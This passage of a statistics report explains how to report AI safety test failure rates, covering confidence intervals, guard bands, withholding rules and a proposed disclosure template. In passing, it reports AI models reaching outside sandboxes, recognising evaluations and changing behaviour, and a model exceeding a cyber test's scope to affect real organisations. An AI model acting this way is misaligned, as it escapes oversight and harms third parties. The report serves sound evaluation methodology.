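√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*].

Multiplying it by 1.96 gives the margin on each side of the gap for a 95 per cent interval.

| Comparison | Gap (percentage points) | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|
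| Opus 5.5 minus Mythos 5.2 | 0.2 | −0.9 to 1.3 |
| Sonnet 5.5 minus Opus 5.5 | 1.8 | 0.5 to 3.1 |
| Sonnet 5.5 minus Mythos 5.2 | 2.0 | 0.7 to 3.3 |
| Mythos 5 minus Mythos 5.2 | 35.9 | 33.5 to 38.3 |

The data do not show whether Mythos 5.2 or Opus 5.5 has the lower failure rate. If the true gap were 0.2 points, a test would need about 120,000 scenarios per model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

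The formula is too pessimistic if both models attempted the same scenarios, because a scenario's difficulty then affects both. A tester can then look only at the scenarios where one model failed and the other did not. Allowing for rounding, Opus 5.5 failed in three to five more scenarios than Mythos 5.2. The strongest evidence of a difference would be five scenarios in which only Opus failed and none in which only Mythos did. If the two models were equally likely to be the one that failed, a split of five to none in either direction would occur one time in 16, so even this split would not meet the usual standard of one in 20.

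The gap between Sonnet 5.5 and the two better models looks real, but it could be due to chance if the scenarios fall into groups. Anthropic built a related test, Siren, from 26 sandbox environments. If it built this test the same way, each environment would account for about 69 of the 1,800 scenarios. A correlation of just 0.013 within environments would then make the gap between Sonnet and Opus inconclusive under the design-effect formula, unless testing the models on the same scenarios made up for it.

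The gap between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 would remain statistically significant after almost any such correction. Even if all the scenarios in an environment gave the same result, so that the test amounted to 26 trials, the gap would be about 3.5 standard errors.

Siren also shows why a rate needs a description of what the tester counted. Faisal reports that the newest models reached outside the sandbox in 21 to 32 per cent of more than 1,700 scenarios. Anthropic separately counted cases where a model used outside material in a way that no reasonable reading of its task allowed, and found rates of 0.6 to 1.6 per cent. A journalist could quote either range as the "escape rate".

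The failure rate also depended on the instructions. When Anthropic named the type of sandbox and listed six explicit rules about its boundary, the models became 68 to 96 per cent less likely to reach outside the sandbox. With two further changes, the rate of unreasonable use fell to zero for five of the six models. If those runs also covered 1,700 scenarios, zero failures would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.18 per cent, but that bound would not apply if a customer gave the model different instructions.

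Another result for Mythos 5.2 is a share of scores at or above a threshold. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a measure of whether a model recognises that it is being tested and changes its behaviour in response. An AI judge scores each test transcript from 1 to 10 using readings of the model's internal state, and Anthropic reports the share that score 6 or higher. That share was 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

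A gap between 43 and 36 per cent exceeds 1.96 standard errors only with at least about 370 independent transcripts per model. A gap between 36 and 35 per cent requires about 17,600. The judge's scoring errors can also bias the share, however many transcripts it scores. cheema raises the more basic objection that confusing wording and incomplete results make it unclear how common this awareness is.

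### An interval beside the estimate

The simplest way to report sampling error is to print a confidence interval next to the rate. Kaur points out that a laboratory can do this with the data it already has.

For example, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives exact counts for a test of Mythos 5 by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. These counts give an observed rate of 21 per cent and a two-sided 95 per cent Clopper-Pearson interval of 10 to 36 per cent. The interval applies to further runs of the same exercise. If all 43 runs used one challenge, we can infer little from them about how often the model would do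 this in other challenges.

An interval leaves the decision to the reader. If it includes the limit, one reader may approve the model because the estimate is below the limit, and another may reject it because the interval's upper end is above it. The interval also accounts only for chance, not for an inaccurate judge or an unrepresentative set of prompts.

A report that compares models should also give an interval for the difference between them, because readers tend to compare separate intervals by checking whether they overlap. In the sandbox test, the intervals for Opus 5.5 (2.5 to 4.2 per cent) and Sonnet 5.5 (4.1 to 6.2 per cent) overlap slightly, yet the interval for the difference excludes zero.

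### A guard band

Engineers who check manufactured parts have a stricter method. Suppose a shaft must be no thicker than 10.00 millimetres and the gauge may be wrong by up to 0.02. A factory that wants to be sure of each part will accept only shafts that measure 9.98 or less. The 0.02 millimetre difference is called the guard band. JCGM 106, a 2012 international guide on measurement uncertainty and conformity, defines it as the interval between the limit on the true value and the limit on the measured value.

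For a failure rate, the equivalent is to pass a model only if the upper confidence bound is below the limit. The guard band depends on the number of trials. With 400 trials and a limit of 1 per cent, one failure puts the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound at about 1.2 per cent, so a model passes only if it has no failures, and the guard band covers the whole range from 0 to 1 per cent. A model can pass with up to four failures in 1,000 trials (0.4 per cent), 17 in 2,550 (0.67 per cent) or 83 in 10,000 (0.83 per cent).

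The next table compares this rule with one that passes any model whose observed failure rate is 1 per cent or less. Both rules apply to 400 independent trials.

| True failure rate (%) | Chance of passing if the estimate must be at or below 1% (%) | Chance of passing if the upper bound must be below 1% (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 99.9 | 67 |
| 0.5 | 95 | 13 |
| 1.0 | 63 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 28 | 0.2 |
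| 2.0 | 10 | under 0.1 |

The guard band nearly eliminates wrongful passes, but it rejects a model with half the permitted failure rate 87 per cent of the time.

A guard band can also go on the other side of the limit. In an example from JCGM 106, police want to be confident that a driver broke the speed limit before they issue a ticket, so they act only on readings well above it. A regulator that has to prove a developer broke a 1 per cent limit might likewise require the lower confidence bound to be above 1 per cent, which takes at least nine failures in 400 trials.

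A result of one to eight failures therefore proves neither compliance nor a breach at the 95 per cent standard. Whether to treat such a result as a pass or a fail is a policy choice. If a wrongful release would be much worse than a delay, the developer should have to show that the rate is below the limit. The developer should choose the rule before seeing the result, and the test report should state it.

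### Withholding the rate

The US National Center for Health Statistics has long treated a death rate based on fewer than 20 deaths as unreliable, and prints an asterisk instead of the rate. With 20 deaths, the relative standard error is about 22 per cent.

The same rule would allow the sandbox test's rates for Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5, which are each based on more than 50 failures, but would exclude Siren's lowest rate of unreasonable use, 0.6 per cent, which represents only about ten scenarios. To collect 20 failures, a tester would need 2,000 trials on average if the true rate were 1 per cent, and 20,000 if it were 0.1 per cent.

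The rule keeps readers from making too much of the difference between, say, one failure and two. But it also omits useful information about the safest models, because they have the fewest failures. A model with no failures in 400 trials has an upper bound of 0.75 per cent on its failure rate, which is low enough to pass a 1 per cent limit even though there are too few failures to report a stable rate.

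It also biases the rates that do appear, like any rule that publishes only the higher counts. With 1,000 trials and a true failure rate of 1 per cent, every published rate would be 2 per cent or higher. To avoid this, a tester can withhold the percentage but always publish the two counts and the upper bound. (Health agencies sometimes hide the counts too, to protect patients' privacy, but that reason rarely applies to a model's outputs.)

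The centre's 2017 standards for survey percentages are based on the width of the interval instead. They generally allow a percentage to be reported if its 95 per cent interval is no more than 5 points wide and the sample is large enough. Two failures in 400 trials would meet that standard, since the interval is less than 2 points wide, but the result does not show whether the true rate is below 1 per cent.

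### What Kaur asks testers to publish

Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 fields, which a laboratory would fill in once for each model and harm category. The template is meant for tests that find no failures, but most of its fields apply to any result.

| Subject | What the laboratory states |
|---|---|
| The test | The harm category and threat model; how the testers tried to elicit harm; what counts as one trial |
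| The counts | Independent trials; failures, counted in the same unit; responses per prompt |
| Related prompts | The correlation within groups of prompts; the effective sample size |
| Bounds | The exact 95% upper bound; a second bound that allows for related prompts |
| Comparisons | The smallest difference the test was designed to detect, chosen in advance; the chance of detecting it |
| Weight of evidence | The likelihood ratio required, with the costs and prior odds behind it; how often the procedure succeeds against unsafe models and against acceptable ones; the evidence per trial; the ratio achieved |
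| Scope | The strongest claim that the design supports; how far the prompts differ from real use; whether results hold when prompts are reworded; how the model handles unfamiliar attacks; whether the harm may be too rare for any feasible test |

For the strongest claim, she calculates how many trials are needed. If the unacceptable failure rate is 1 per cent and the acceptable rate is half that, 138 trials without a failure halve the odds that the model is unsafe, and 458 reduce them tenfold. If the unacceptable rate is 0.01 per cent, the same reductions take 13,862 and 46,049 trials. A laboratory that runs 520 prompts without a failure can therefore make a strong claim about a common harm, but it can report only the upper bound for a very rare one.

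Laboratories already hold the counts and bounds that the template needs, but the success rates behind the weight of evidence are hard to obtain, so Kaur's claim that laboratories already hold all the data is less true of those rates. A laboratory that waited until it could complete all 22 fields might publish nothing. The first four rows alone would let outsiders do most of the calculations in this report.

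Published disclosures have often lacked even the counts. In a preliminary review of nine documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, dating from 2023 to May 2025, Kaur found only one binary harm rate reported with exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the documents gave the information about related prompts needed to interpret such a rate. The review does not cover the newer system cards, and the figure of nine in 43 runs that Anthropic reported in October 2026 would meet the test for exact counts.

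Some reports still give percentages without counts. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that one group of unwanted actions occurred in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions. That could mean one case in 20,000 completions or 100 cases in two million. The observed rate is 0.005 per cent in both, but the upper bound is 0.024 per cent for the first and 0.006 per cent for the second. If the limit were 0.01 per cent, only the larger sample would show that the rate was below it.

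### Two failures in 400 trials

Suppose a developer has set a limit of 1 per cent, and a model fails in two of 400 trials. A bad report might read:

> The model produced harmful output in 0.5 per cent of tests, so it meets the 1 per cent safety limit.

A reported failure rate of 0.5 per cent is correct for two failures in 400 trials, but it would also be correct for one in 200 or 50 in 10,000. The one-sided 95 per cent upper bound is 2.35 per cent for one in 200, 1.57 per cent for two in 400 and 0.63 per cent for 50 in 10,000, so only the test with 10,000 trials shows that the rate is below the limit.

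The word "therefore" is also wrong. A model with a true failure rate of 1 per cent would have two failures or fewer in 24 per cent of such tests, and a model at 1.5 per cent would do so in 6 per cent of them. The result is only 1.9 times as likely at a true rate of 0.5 per cent as at 1 per cent, so someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should be about 65 per cent sure of the lower one afterwards.

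The report does not describe the failures either. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. Two answers that repeat widely available information should worry a developer less than two that give working instructions for a serious crime, although the failure rate is the same.

A better report of the same result would be longer:

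The developer drew 400 prompts at random from a pool of 20,000 requests for help with fraud, no two from the same template. The model answered each prompt once, at the settings that customers will use, and two reviewers read every answer. They judged two answers harmful; both described how to alter an invoice, and neither went beyond what a web search would find. The observed failure rate is 0.5 per cent, with a one-sided 95 per cent upper bound of 1.57 per cent, against a limit of 1 per cent. Before the test, the developer decided to pass the model only if the upper bound was below the limit, which for 400 prompts means no failures. The model therefore did not pass, but the test does not show that it exceeds the limit; showing that would have taken at least nine failures. The developer will test it again on 2,550 new prompts and will pass it if no more than 17 answers are harmful. Both tests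 cover single requests from this pool and do not measure how the model responds to people who rephrase a request after a refusal.

The second test starts fresh so that the model gets no extra chances to pass the first. It is large enough that most models with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent will pass.

A developer could instead have decided in advance to pass any model with an observed failure rate of 1 per cent or less. Two failures in 400 would then be a pass, and the report could say so. It should add that this rule has a 28 per cent chance of passing a model whose true failure rate is 1.5 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance of passing one whose true rate is 2 per cent, twice the permitted rate.
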